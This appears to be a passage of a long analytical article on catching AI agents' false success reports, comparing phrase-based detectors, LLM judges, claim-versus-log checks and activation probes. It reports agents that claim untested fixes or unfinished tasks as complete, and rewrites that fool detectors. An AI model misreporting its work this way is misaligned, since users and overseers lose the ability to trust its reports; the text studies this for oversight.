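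The figures for unseen models are high partly because tasks were repeated. Each model family attempted the same benchmark, so a detector tested on an unfamiliar model was still given familiar requests, and could have learned which of them agents usually fail. The figures for unseen tasks better indicate how the detector would do on future customers' requests. By the formulas introduced earlier, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to a g of 1.35 and an accuracy of 75% with groups of equal size. The AUROC of 0.70 for a new business corresponds to a g of 0.74, which happens to equal the bias-corrected estimate for the credibility criteria on human accounts.

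Wording cues also become outdated. When Advani trained a detector on agents from 2024 and tested it on the newer ones, its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.73.

A developer can recover the performance a detector loses in a new business by supplying labelled examples from that business. With 100 false successes and 100 honest failures added to the training data, logistic regression's score rose from 0.69 to 0.83, although the decision trees got worse. But someone first has to find those false successes by checking reports against the database, so the text-based detector can save work on later reports but can't replace that checking.

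Advani's highest figure for unseen tasks, 0.95, comes from AppWorld, where the detectors received the sequence of calls the agent made, such as reading a list of payments several times or placing an order twice, and not the wording of its report. The figure supports examining what agents do, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the AppWorld collection contains no true successes. The detector separated failed runs in which the agent wrote "success" from failed runs in which it wrote "fail", and a developer could do that perfectly by reading the status field.

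The customer-service figures may also reflect more than wording. In the results table, Advani describes the features as coming from the closing message, but in the methods section, as coming from the whole conversation, including tool results, with the closing message alone as a variation. The choice made little difference on randomly drawn conversations, where the closing message alone gave 0.934 and the full text 0.932. Advani doesn't report the two separately for unseen tasks.

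### Did the labels give the answer away?

Advani labelled false successes by their wording and then trained detectors on wording, so the detectors may have merely relearned the phrase lists. Every false success contains a completion phrase and no admission of failure, because Advani selected it that way, but the true successes were not filtered like this. Some may end with a plain "anything else?", and some with "I'm sorry, I can't change that ticket", which is a success if the airline's rules forbid the change.

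A detector could exploit this without any information about truth. Suppose it flags every message that fits the false-success rule, and a share f of the true successes also fit. In a random pair of one false and one true success, the false one is always flagged. The detector ranks the pair correctly if the true one is not flagged, and is reduced to guessing if it is. So

AUROC = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2.

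If 60% of true successes fitted the rule, the phrase lists alone would give an AUROC of 0.70. Advani doesn't report the actual percentage.

Advani ran three checks on this problem. One was to remove the 30 most important features and retrain the decision trees, which lowered the AUROC on random conversations only from 0.940 to 0.939. Most of the 30 came directly from the phrase lists ("has been", "successfully", "refund of", "I cannot", "to a human"). But they accounted for only 22% of the total importance, and the more than 1,800 remaining features could include other fragments of the same phrases.

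In another check, Advani trained a detector on everything except the closing message, and it still scored 0.924. That score is hard to explain if the detector only copied the labels. But it is weak support for judging reports by their wording, because the remaining text includes the tool results and the tasks were familiar.

The third check used AppWorld, where the labels share no words with the features. It shows that false success is real and not a product of the phrase lists, but the AppWorld detectors did not use the reports' wording, so their results are not evidence that wording reveals false success.

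Together, the checks make it unlikely that the detectors only reproduced the lists, but they don't show how much the lists contributed to the 0.83. The same doubt applies to the 0.70 for a new business, since Advani used the same lists for both. A cleaner test would also apply the completion list to the true successes, and compare only messages that claim completion.

### Language models as judges

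The usual way to check an agent's work automatically is to have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani gave about 300 tau2-bench conversations to five of these judges and asked each whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was in that answer. The table shows how well their answers separated false successes from true ones.

| Judge | Full conversation | Closing message removed | All of the agent's prose removed | Full conversation plus the correct solution |
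|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

Giving the judges a checklist, or telling them to go through the conversation turn by turn, didn't help either.

Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. To support this, Advani compares false successes with honest failures. Neither group completed the task, so a judge that went by the database would rate them alike, but the judges consistently rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed. Advani measured the gap for three judges, and their average failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for conversations that ended in an admission than for those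 that ended in a claim of success.

However, confident language can't be the whole cause. If it were, removing the closing message should have made the judges accurate, but their average AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, a change well within the margin of error. They also favoured false successes over honest failures even when they could see none of the agent's prose. Something in the actions must have looked like success, perhaps because an agent that hands a customer to a human has usually done less. The judges were also bad at working out from the tool results whether the database was right.

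On AppWorld, the same kind of judge scored at most 0.54, which Advani presents as a second failure. That comparison is unfair to the judges because Advani asked whether the agent had completed its task, and it had not done so in any run. A perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored exactly 0.5.

### A preference for confidence and detail

Other experiments suggest that presentation sways LLM judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that rewriting one candidate answer in a more assertive tone shifted verdicts, although one of the judging procedures it tested largely prevented this. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models that handle both images and text judged wrong answers with and without an explanation attached. A plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate by about 13 percentage points. A plain justification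 worked as well as deliberate persuasion, so an agent can mislead a judge without trying to persuade it. The literature reviews in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) add that LLM judges favour longer answers, are swayed by fake references and mark down answers that express uncertainty.

That last habit is the reverse of CBCA, which treats admitted gaps and doubts as signs of credibility. Language models do share CBCA's view that detail makes a statement more credible, though perhaps too readily. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) had three models judge human statements (courtroom testimony, descriptions of friends and hotel reviews) and explain their verdicts. All three often cited specific detail, or the lack of it, and those verdicts were right 58% to 86% of the time, depending on the model and the material.

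The researchers examined 86 hotel reviews for which Llama 3.1 had mentioned detail in its explanation. The model called all 67 reviews that lacked detail deceptive, although 13 were genuine. It called all 19 detailed ones truthful, although paid writers had made up seven of them. It treated vagueness just as rigidly, classing 16 descriptions of friends as deceptive for being vague, although 11 were honest. The models wrote their explanations after giving their verdicts, so the explanations may not show what decided the verdicts. All three models are also now old.

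### Newer judges do better, but not because of the report

Advani's judges are also old by late-2026 standards. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested four newer ones on 1,240 conversations from the original tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged about a quarter of both the failed and the successful conversations. Under the usual assumptions, those error rates correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.81, far above any in Advani's table. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Li's failures included honest ones, which are easier to recognise. The other three judges were worse or differently biased. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations, and GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successful ones, often because the agent had broken a procedural rule that doesn't affect the benchmark's score.

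These judges read whole conversations, so their results don't show what the final message contributes. Li measured that in a randomized experiment with coding agents. Judges decided whether a patch (a set of changes to the code) fixed a reported problem, and their decisions were checked against the project's own tests. They saw each patch alone, with the agent's final message about it, or with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. Li expected the message about the patch to make judges accept more patches that failed the tests.

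| Judge | Change in acceptance of failed patches when the agent's message was added, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 | −4.2 to 1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 | −2.8 to 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

The messages had no detectable effect, and the intervals rule out a large average one. Swapping the right message for the wrong one made no clear difference either. This limits Advani's explanation, because confident messages did not mislead these judges when they could see the work itself. The messages also did not detectably help the judges tell good patches from bad ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn something from them. The judges had plenty of room to improve, since in Li's main experiment, where they saw only the patches, they typically accepted between 40% and 66% of the failed ones.

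### Changing only the last message

Advani also tried to fool both kinds of detector. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success confidently, while the rest of each conversation stayed the same. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund "has been processed and approved successfully". The verdict changed in 10 of 50 cases for the word-counting detector and in 11 of 45 for each of two LLM judges. Advani concludes that the two methods are about equally vulnerable.

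The two figures mean different things. An honest failure rewritten to claim success is a false success by Advani's definition, so the detector should flag it. Its ten changed verdicts were therefore correct, and it apparently missed most of the other 40 false successes. For the judges, a changed verdict presumably meant that they now wrongly rated the task as complete, which happened in 11 of 45 cases. On this reading, the rewriting misled the judges less often than the detector.

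The test is small, and Advani calls it preliminary. It also leaves out the more worrying case, in which an agent rewrites a false success until the detector passes it. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with stories people had invented, and the accuracy of their word-counting classifier fell to 51%.

### Local vocabulary and credibility criteria

A detector would differ from a credibility criterion even if it still worked after every rewrite. The theory behind a criterion predicts how true and invented accounts should differ before anyone has seen the data, and the prediction should hold for different kinds of events, such as a burglary and a stolen bag. The word-counting detector relies only on associations in its training set, and no theory of lying explains why "refund of" should be its fourth most important feature.

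One possible reason is that a report's wording reveals the type of task, and some tasks produce more false reports than others. Suppose an airline's agents handle 1,000 refunds and 1,000 seat changes, and falsely report success in 300 of the refunds but only 50 of the seat changes. Suppose also that they word true and false reports of each task identically. The word "refund" then appears in 86% of the false reports and 42% of the true ones, and a detector that looks only for that word reaches an AUROC of 0.72. Knowing which requests go wrong more often is useful to the airline, but the detector couldn't help decide which of two refund reports to believe, and it would fail at a company that doesn't give refunds. Testing on unseen tasks doesn't expose the problem, since reports on new refund requests also contain the word.

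The drop from 0.83 to 0.70 or less between businesses fits this account. Advani found that removing entity names didn't narrow the gap, so the detectors must depend on local vocabulary beyond those names.

Language models detect deception poorly even when they are given a theory of it. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) had four models judge 700 human statements using each of seven theories of deception. The prompt stated the theory's core principles, and in half of the runs the model also had access to passages from the theory's main publications. Average accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as for people without a method, and the passages made no difference. Accuracy was highest, at 58.8%, with the theory that treats details and complications as signs of truth.

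The theories mostly changed how readily the models called a statement true. The models called 88% of the statements true under a theory that treats honesty as the normal case, and 32% under one that counts only details an investigator could check. They still separated true statements from false ones almost as poorly as before. A trained human rater might apply the same ideas better, and the models had no labelled examples to learn from. But the result gives no reason to expect a language model with a credibility checklist to outperform Advani's word counts.

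### What remains for a reader who sees only the report

In recent preprints, no successor to Advani's detectors is trained on final reports alone. Newer methods also use the record of the agent's work. The detector that Yang and colleagues built compares each claim with the actions that preceded it, and the judge in *DecepEval* (2026) receives the tool calls, code changes and test results. Kezendirane's *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) does include a condition in which a monitor sees only the task and the report, and it describes a case that shows how little information such a monitor has. An agent must reconcile six orders. It reconciles three, removes the other three from the list, and truthfully reports that everything on the list is complete. Another agent honestly works through all six but gets some quantities wrong and overstates its accuracy, so it looks worse than the first when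 the two are judged by their wording alone.

False claims don't always sound confident. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent had tested a rebuilt plugin only against a stand-in for the real program. It wrote that the plugin "should start normally", which was hedged but still went beyond the evidence. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

An admission that the work is incomplete is a more dependable cue. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 reports, the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as about 16%. The pattern is also partly a matter of definition, because a report that claims less contains less that could be false. A developer could reasonably use this cue to decide which reports to check first, but it doesn't help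 distinguish false claims of completion from true ones.

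## What is gained by checking claims against records?

A developer who can open the execution record can check whether the payment agent ran its tests by looking for the test command, rather than guessing from the agent's wording. Psychologists have two methods that similarly tie a person's account to outside evidence. Both seem more robust than CBCA against liars who know how the method works.

### Details that an investigator could check

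The verifiability approach assumes that liars face a dilemma. An account with few details looks suspicious, but any checkable detail could expose the lie, so the theory predicts that liars will prefer details nobody can check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, give the example of a smoker in a park who drops his last cigarette on wet grass because a rabbit startled him. A CBCA rater could credit the rabbit as an unexpected complication, but the verifiability approach gives it no credit because nobody could confirm it. A detail is verifiable only if it concerns something the speaker did with an identifiable person, something an identifiable person saw, or something that left a record, such as a card payment.

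The measured differences are modest. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details than liars by 0.49 standard deviations (interval 0.25 to 0.74). Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, found a difference of 0.42 standard deviations in the number of verifiable details and 0.49 in their share of all details. Loconte and colleagues convert 0.49 to an accuracy of 59.7%, and the interval from 0.25 to 0.74 corresponds to about 55% to 64%. The credibility criteria do slightly better on average, even after the correction for bias.

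The approach can work better when people know about it. In 2014, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher told half of their participants that the investigator would like verifiable details. According to Vrij, Leal and colleagues, this widened the gap between truth tellers and liars, because truth tellers added more of these details than liars did. An honest person can name the friend they met or mention the receipt they kept, but a liar may have no such friend or receipt to mention.

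Verschuere and colleagues repeated the forewarned half of this experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam. The liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the truth tellers spent 15 minutes on ordinary campus activities. Both groups then wrote an account of innocent activities. Truth tellers gave 7.18 verifiable details on average and liars 3.76, a gap of 0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.14 in the original. Everyone had received the warning, so the replication couldn't show whether the warning helps. Palena and colleagues found that the effect varied with whether a study gave such a warning, but studies with a warning may differ from the others in other ways. The Amsterdam warning may also have been weak, since only 46% of participants thought it likely that anyone would check their details.

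A plain count of all details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, by 0.80 standard deviations in the replication and 1.56 in the original. This casts doubt on whether sorting details by checkability adds anything. The raters counted the details that an investigator could have checked but didn't check them, so the verifiability approach is still a way of judging an account by its content.

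Judging an agent's report by how many checkable details it contains could easily fail. A human liar has reason to avoid such details, but the payment agent volunteered a test count that anyone with the log could refute, and Claude Fable 5 gave file and line counts for a security audit it had left unfinished. Both reports would score well on a count of checkable details, but comparing them with the logs would expose them.

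### Why outside evidence is harder to coach against

In the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, the interviewer holds back evidence until the suspect has given a free account. Suppose a camera filmed the exam thief at the mailbox. A thief who doesn't know about the camera will probably not mention the mailbox, so the account will conflict with the film. Vrij, Leal and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Luke and colleagues in which liars learned how the technique works. These liars disclosed more about their critical activities than uninformed liars, but were still less forthcoming than truth tellers.

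A liar coached on CBCA can add a quotation or an admitted gap to a story, but will find it much harder to produce a camera recording that supports it. Learning how claims are checked against records helps a liar only as far as the liar can guess what evidence exists and fit the story around it.

An agent seldom has to guess what its log shows, because the log is usually in its context. Surprise therefore matters less with agents than with people, but an agent still can't add a test command to the log by writing a good report. If a developer penalised every report that conflicts with the log, an agent could avoid the penalty by doing the work, by admitting that it hadn't, or by making claims too vague to check. Only the vague claims would defeat the purpose, and the developer could limit them by requiring each report to state the commands run and their results, much as an interviewer might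 tell witnesses to give checkable details. An honest agent could copy these details from its log, whereas an agent that had skipped the work would have to invent details that conflict with the log. The experiments on people suggest that this requirement would help, but it would still need to be tested on agents.

### Checking the payment agent's report

Suppose the payment agent writes: "I read the payment code carefully and fixed the double charge in the retry handler. Ran the full suite, 212 tests passed." As before, the log contains a search, two file reads and one edit.

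A checker, whether a person or a program, can proceed as follows:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. For each claim, work out which tool call must exist if the claim is true.
3. Look for that call in the log.
4. Confirm that it ran without an error.
5. Compare its output with the claim.
6. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or uncheckable.

| Claim | What the log should contain | What it contains | Verdict |
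|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment code | Reads of the relevant files | Two reads | Supported for those two files |
| Read it carefully | No particular call | – | Uncheckable |
| Changed the retry handler | An edit to that file | One edit, no error | Supported |
| The change stops the double charge | A test or trial payment | Neither | Uncheckable from this log |
| Ran the full suite | A test command | None | Contradicted |
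| 212 tests passed | Output with that count | None | Contradicted |

The last two verdicts rely on the log being complete, with any subagents' logs included.

After finding a test command, the checker still has to look at what the command covered and when it ran. If the agent had run only the nine tests in one folder, its claim about the full suite would still be false. If it had run all 212 tests and then edited the retry handler again, the result would apply to an older version of the code, as in the *AgentSWE* case.

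A checker can find an omitted test run by starting from the user's request rather than the report's claims, because an omission produces no claim to check. The developer asked for a test run, so the checker looks for one in the log and, if there is none, looks for an admission in the report. This is a clear advantage over the credibility criteria. Smyth and colleagues also started from the request in OverclaimBench, where software first identified which of the requested files had entered the agent's context.

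Software can search for a command, read an error code or compare two numbers. Splitting prose into claims and deciding what each one implies takes more judgement, so most developers would probably use a language model for that part, which can make mistakes.

### A map from claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that organises a log for this kind of review. The tool runs alongside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and copies the session as it proceeds. Ordinary software converts the copy into a list of messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and assigns the groups to phases, including inspection, validation and the final claim.

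The model also draws labelled links between the groups. A "produces" link runs from a command to the file it created, a "checked by" link from a change to its test, and a "supports" link from evidence to a claim. A reviewer can start at a claim in the final report, follow the links backwards and open the original command output. The payment agent's claim about 212 tests should have no link to a test run.

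In one of two case studies, an agent running on GPT-5.5 added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and another test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported a single passing run. The map separated the two runs, so a reviewer could tell which behaviour each had covered. A yes-or-no verdict on the claim would not show how much of it the evidence supports.

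The links are the map's weak point. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groups and links can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so they keep the original entries visible. If the model mistakenly linked the 212 tests to the edit, a hurried reviewer might take the false claim as supported. Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figure, and neither of their case studies is about catching a false report. They show that such a map is feasible, but we don't know how many false claims a reviewer would catch with it.

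### How well do judges use a record?

Xu and colleagues measured something close to claim checking when they compared MCAIR, their own detector, with LLM judges. They collected 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models, some on Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks and others on similar tasks that the agent could complete. In 940 runs, the report was unfaithful because it claimed or implied success on an impossible task. The other 2,270 runs included 1,431 real successes and 839 honest admissions of failure.

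Each judge received the task, the files and the final answer, with or without the full record. The table gives AUROCs. The second-to-last row is a calculation explained below.

| Detector | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, final answer | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full record | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, final answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full record | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
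| Recognising impossible tasks only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MCAIR | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The full record helped DeepSeek-V3.2 but not GPT-4o-mini, which did worse with it on one of the three models. Xu and colleagues suggest that long records contain distracting material, such as drafts and irrelevant errors. In their tests, the last 30% of the record was often as useful as the whole.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Every unfaithful run came from an impossible task, and every success from a possible one. Imagine a detector that recognises impossible tasks perfectly but learns nothing about the report. It ranks every unfaithful run above every success and has to guess between unfaithful runs and honest failures. With S successes and H honest failures,

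AUROC = (S + H/2) / (S + H).

For Qwen3-14B, S is 478 and H is 259, which gives 0.82. The judges scored at or near this level, so their results don't show that they could compare a report with a record.

Another result from Xu and colleagues suggests that working out what happened is harder than judging whether a report is honest about it. They told GPT-4o-mini that the task was impossible and why, then asked only whether the final answer was honest about this. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 564 of 584 reports, or 96.6%. The same model had reached an AUROC of about 0.8 when it had to work out what had happened. The two tests aren't equivalent, since the easier one left out successful runs, and a current model would probably read a long record better than GPT-4o-mini, which is old. Still, the results favour using software to establish the facts wherever possible, and a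 language model only to check whether the report matches them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

MCAIR doesn't compare claims with the record at all. It reads the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. In Qwen3-14B, each layer represents each small piece of text as 5,120 numbers. MCAIR records them from one layer at the end of the input to each step, just before the model writes. It combines three sets of numbers:

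z = [h₁ ; c ; h_T].

Here h₁ comes from the first step and h_T from the step that produces the final report. c is an average over the two or three steps before the report, weighted toward the later ones. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs converts a compressed version of z into a risk between 0 and 1. Advani's word-counting detector uses the same method on phrases. h_T is taken just before the model writes its report, so MCAIR predicts whether the report will be false without using its text.

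MCAIR's AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 are well above the 0.80 to 0.82 for recognising impossible tasks. If the test runs had the same mix as the full dataset, MCAIR would need an AUROC of at least 0.75 to 0.83 between unfaithful runs and honest failures to reach 0.91 to 0.93 overall, even if it separated unfaithful runs from successes perfectly. It therefore appears to pick up something about the coming report. At its standard cut-off, it caught 83% to 88% of unfaithful runs, and 73% to 78% of the runs it flagged were unfaithful.

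It also works while the agent is still running. When the risk rose above 0.5, Xu and colleagues told the agent to stop and review the evidence it had obtained, and they did the same before accepting a risky final report. Across two models and three versions of the prompt, this cut unfaithful reports from an average of 57% to 16% of runs. However, they tested the correction only on impossible tasks, where admitting failure is always right, so the experiment can't show how often the same message would lead an agent to withdraw a true claim. They also didn't compare this with sending the message to every agent regardless of risk, so some of the improvement may come from the message and not from the detector.

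MCAIR adapts poorly to unfamiliar work without new examples. When web research was left out of its training data, its AUROC on web research tasks was 0.50 for Qwen3-8B, the same as guessing. Adding up to 36 labelled examples raised it to 0.84. All three models are also small. Customers of a proprietary model usually can't see its internal activity, though the company that runs it can.

In one case that MCAIR missed, an agent had to find the last ingredient of a puzzle in a presentation, but the slides contained only random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone", and MCAIR put the risk at 0.0004. Checking the answer against the slides would have shown that nothing like it appeared there.

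### When somebody else can check

Independent checks might also prevent false reports. The best hint comes from Advani's customer-service conversations. False successes made up 3% of failures in telecoms, where the customer could check the result, but 45% to 48% for the airline and the retailer, where only the agent could change the records. As a share of all conversations, false successes made up 0.4% in telecoms and roughly 10% in the other two.

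Advani treats this as an observation because there was only one setting of the second kind, and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecoms tasks also differ from refunds and flight changes in other ways, and Advani's phrase lists for labelling conversations may fit them less well. But labelling is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The lists left 18% of telecoms failures unclassified, and even if all of these were false successes, the share would rise only to about 21%.

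Even if the customer's ability to check caused the drop, the agent may not have become more honest. A customer whose phone still has no signal can say so, and the agent then has to keep working or admit that it failed. The agent might have made the false claim earlier in the conversation, which Advani's labels would not capture because they are based on the last message. A fairer experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

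### What a record can't settle

The log may be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found that the software that saves Codex's actions as they happen can miss some of them, so they also keep the full transcript and list any entries their program can't interpret. When part of a log is missing, the absence of a test command doesn't show that the tests didn't run, so the claim that they ran should be judged "uncheckable". An agent can also falsify records that it can influence.

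Another problem is that a vague claim can refer to several different actions. If the payment agent writes that it "verified the fix", it might mean that it ran the tests, tried one payment or reread its own edit. A checker that requires a test run will flag some honest reports, while one that accepts any later look at the code will pass some false ones. The developer can avoid this choice by asking the agent which command it means.

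A log can also confirm an agent's report when the work itself is poor. All 212 tests might run and pass without any of them covering a repeated charge. To find out whether customers are still charged twice, the developer has to test the payment service itself, because the agent's log contains only what the agent did and saw. If the agent had deleted a failing test before the run, the log would contain the deletion, but a checker looking only for "212 passed" would miss it.

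Claims such as "reviewed carefully" are the hardest to check. A log can refute one by showing that the agent never opened the files, but it can't confirm that the agent examined the files it opened. The defects that Smyth and colleagues planted offer a partial test. They first confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the defect. If an agent then reads a file and misses the defect planted there, the developer has some evidence that the review wasn't careful, though this works only in a test prepared in advance.

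## How many honest reports would be flagged?

A detector that is right 70% of the time can still be wrong about nearly every report it flags. Suppose a developer runs one on 10,000 reports, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, a figure taken from the uncorrected average for human accounts.

If 2% of 10,000 reports are false, there are 200 false reports and 9,800 honest ones. The detector flags 140 of the false reports and 2,940 (30%) of the honest ones, so only 4.5% of the reports it flags are false. That share rises to about 57% if 36% of all reports are false. The table adds two other base rates.

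| Base rate | False reports | Caught | Missed | Honest reports flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 2,988 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 200 | 140 | 60 | 2,940 | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 2,700 | 21% |
| 36% | 3,600 | 2,520 | 1,080 | 1,920 | 57% |

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

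For this detector, a flag multiplies the odds that a report is false by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If 2% of reports are false, a flag raises those odds from 1:49 to 1:21. Flags are right more often than wrong only if more than 30% of reports are false. For half of the flags to be right at a 2% base rate, the detector would need a specificity of 98.6% with the same sensitivity.

The table's 2% rate is rounded up from 1.8%, the share of real coding sessions with severe overselling. The 36% is the share of all OverclaimBench runs in which Smyth and colleagues found explicit overclaims. Neither rate applies in every setting, and the other two rates in the table roughly match the shares of false successes in Advani's telecoms conversations (0.4%) and in the airline and retail conversations (10%).

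The rate of false reports also depends on whether a study counts runs or individual reports. In one part of *AgentSWE*, coding agents edited an existing agent. The researchers compared the edited agent's claims with its records and found a contradiction in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an agent (39%). They counted a run if any of its test cases contained a contradiction, so the share of individual reports that were false was probably lower.

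Government agencies have faced the same problem with the polygraph. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than the research supports. A cut-off that catches eight spies also fails 1,598 loyal employees, while one that fails only 39 loyal employees catches only two spies. The council advised agencies to treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate further. It noted that doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate one to follow it, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. For many of an agent's claims, the execution record can serve as the more accurate follow-up test.

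### Flagging a fixed share of reports

A developer who has time to check only some of the records can set a number and start with the reports the detector scores as most suspect. Advani measured how this would work for the word-counting detector with decision trees and for the strongest LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the conversations without their closing messages.

| Share flagged | Detector: false successes found | Detector: flags that are right | Judge: false successes found | Judge: flags that are right |
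|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable because the test sets had different base rates. False successes made up about 7% of the detector's set and 45% of the judge's. These figures come from multiplying the share flagged by the share of flags that were right, then dividing by the share of false successes found. The judge's flags were right 58% of the time, only a little better than the 45% expected from flagging at random. But even a perfect judge could have found only 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of that set.

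If 7% of conversations are false successes, the judge's error rates imply that flagging 10% of conversations would catch about 16% of the false successes, and about 11% of the flags would be correct. The detector still does much better. Newer judges would probably narrow the gap, given how Claude Opus 5.5 performed in Li's tests.

The detector's own figures are probably too optimistic for new work, because they correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94, its result on randomly drawn conversations. On unseen tasks, its AUROC was 0.83. If scores follow bell curves, flagging 10% of conversations at that AUROC would find about 46% of the false successes, and 32% of the flags would be right. In an unfamiliar business, the best AUROC any of the detectors reached was 0.70, which lowers these estimates to 27% and 19%.

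### Ranking reports for a record check

Even a weak detector can help a developer decide which records to check first. Suppose that 700 of 10,000 conversations end in a false success and the developer can check 1,000 of them. Checking 1,000 at random would find about 70 false successes. By Advani's figures, checking the 1,000 that the detector rates most suspect would find about 500, or about 320 if the tasks were new to the detector and 190 if the business were new to it.

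None of these results would justify accusing an agent based on its score, because even in the best case, half of the 1,000 flagged conversations contain no false success. The developer can't use the score to clear an agent either, because about 200 false successes remain among the 9,000 unchecked conversations. Advani likewise calls the detector "a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor".

Ranking a report also has to take less time than the check it is meant to save. Advani's detector takes about a millisecond per conversation, and an LLM judge takes about four seconds. A person scoring a report on 19 criteria would need far longer, and could probably search the log for a test command faster. Credibility criteria would make sense as a filter only if software could apply them, or if the record took a long time to check.

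### When to check every record

Manufacturers face a similar choice when parts arrive from a supplier. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a rule that the quality expert W. E. Deming proposed in 1986. Inspecting every part pays if the share of defective parts is greater than

cost of inspecting one part / cost of accepting a defective one.

Otherwise, inspecting none is cheaper. For agents, the inspection is a record check and the defect is a false report that nobody catches.

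A detector splits the reports into flagged and unflagged ones, and the developer can apply Deming's rule to each group. At a base rate of 2%, the imaginary detector flags 3,080 reports, of which 140 are false, and leaves 6,920 unflagged, of which 60 are false. Checking the flagged reports is worthwhile if an uncaught false report costs more than 22 times as much as a check. Checking the unflagged reports as well is worthwhile if an uncaught false report costs more than 115 times as much. Checking only the flagged reports is therefore the cheapest policy only when the ratio is between 22 and 115.

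At a base rate of 36%, the two values fall to 1.8 and 5.1. On jobs like those in OverclaimBench, a developer should therefore check every record once an uncaught false report costs about five times as much as a check. (These figures treat the detector as free and assume that a record check always gives the right answer.)

A program that looks for a test command takes almost no effort to run, so the developer may as well run it on every report that mentions tests. But if a person needs half an hour to read the log of a long review, checking every log at a base rate of 2% saves time only if an uncaught false report wastes more than about 58 hours of work. Ranking is therefore most useful for claims that only a person can check.

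The harm from an uncaught false report is hard to estimate because it depends on what happens before someone catches it. Baudin makes the same point about defective parts, which do more damage the further they travel before someone finds them. A false test result that the developer notices the same afternoon might require only one more test run, but it could do far more harm if the payment service goes live or other agents build on it first.

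### Why some checks should be random

If the developer opens only the records of flagged reports, every false report they find will be one the detector caught, so the detector will seem to miss nothing. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer.

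Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer. If that rate holds for all 400 patients with normal scans, about 50 of them have cancer. The same reasoning gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so the scan's sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged reports too. Lawyers do something similar when software sorts documents for a lawsuit. They draw a random sample from the documents that nobody plans to read and count how many are relevant, which they call an elusion test. According to ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, this test is joining or even replacing older ways of validating the software. (ACEDS is an association of specialists in electronic evidence, and TAR stands for technology-assisted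 review.)

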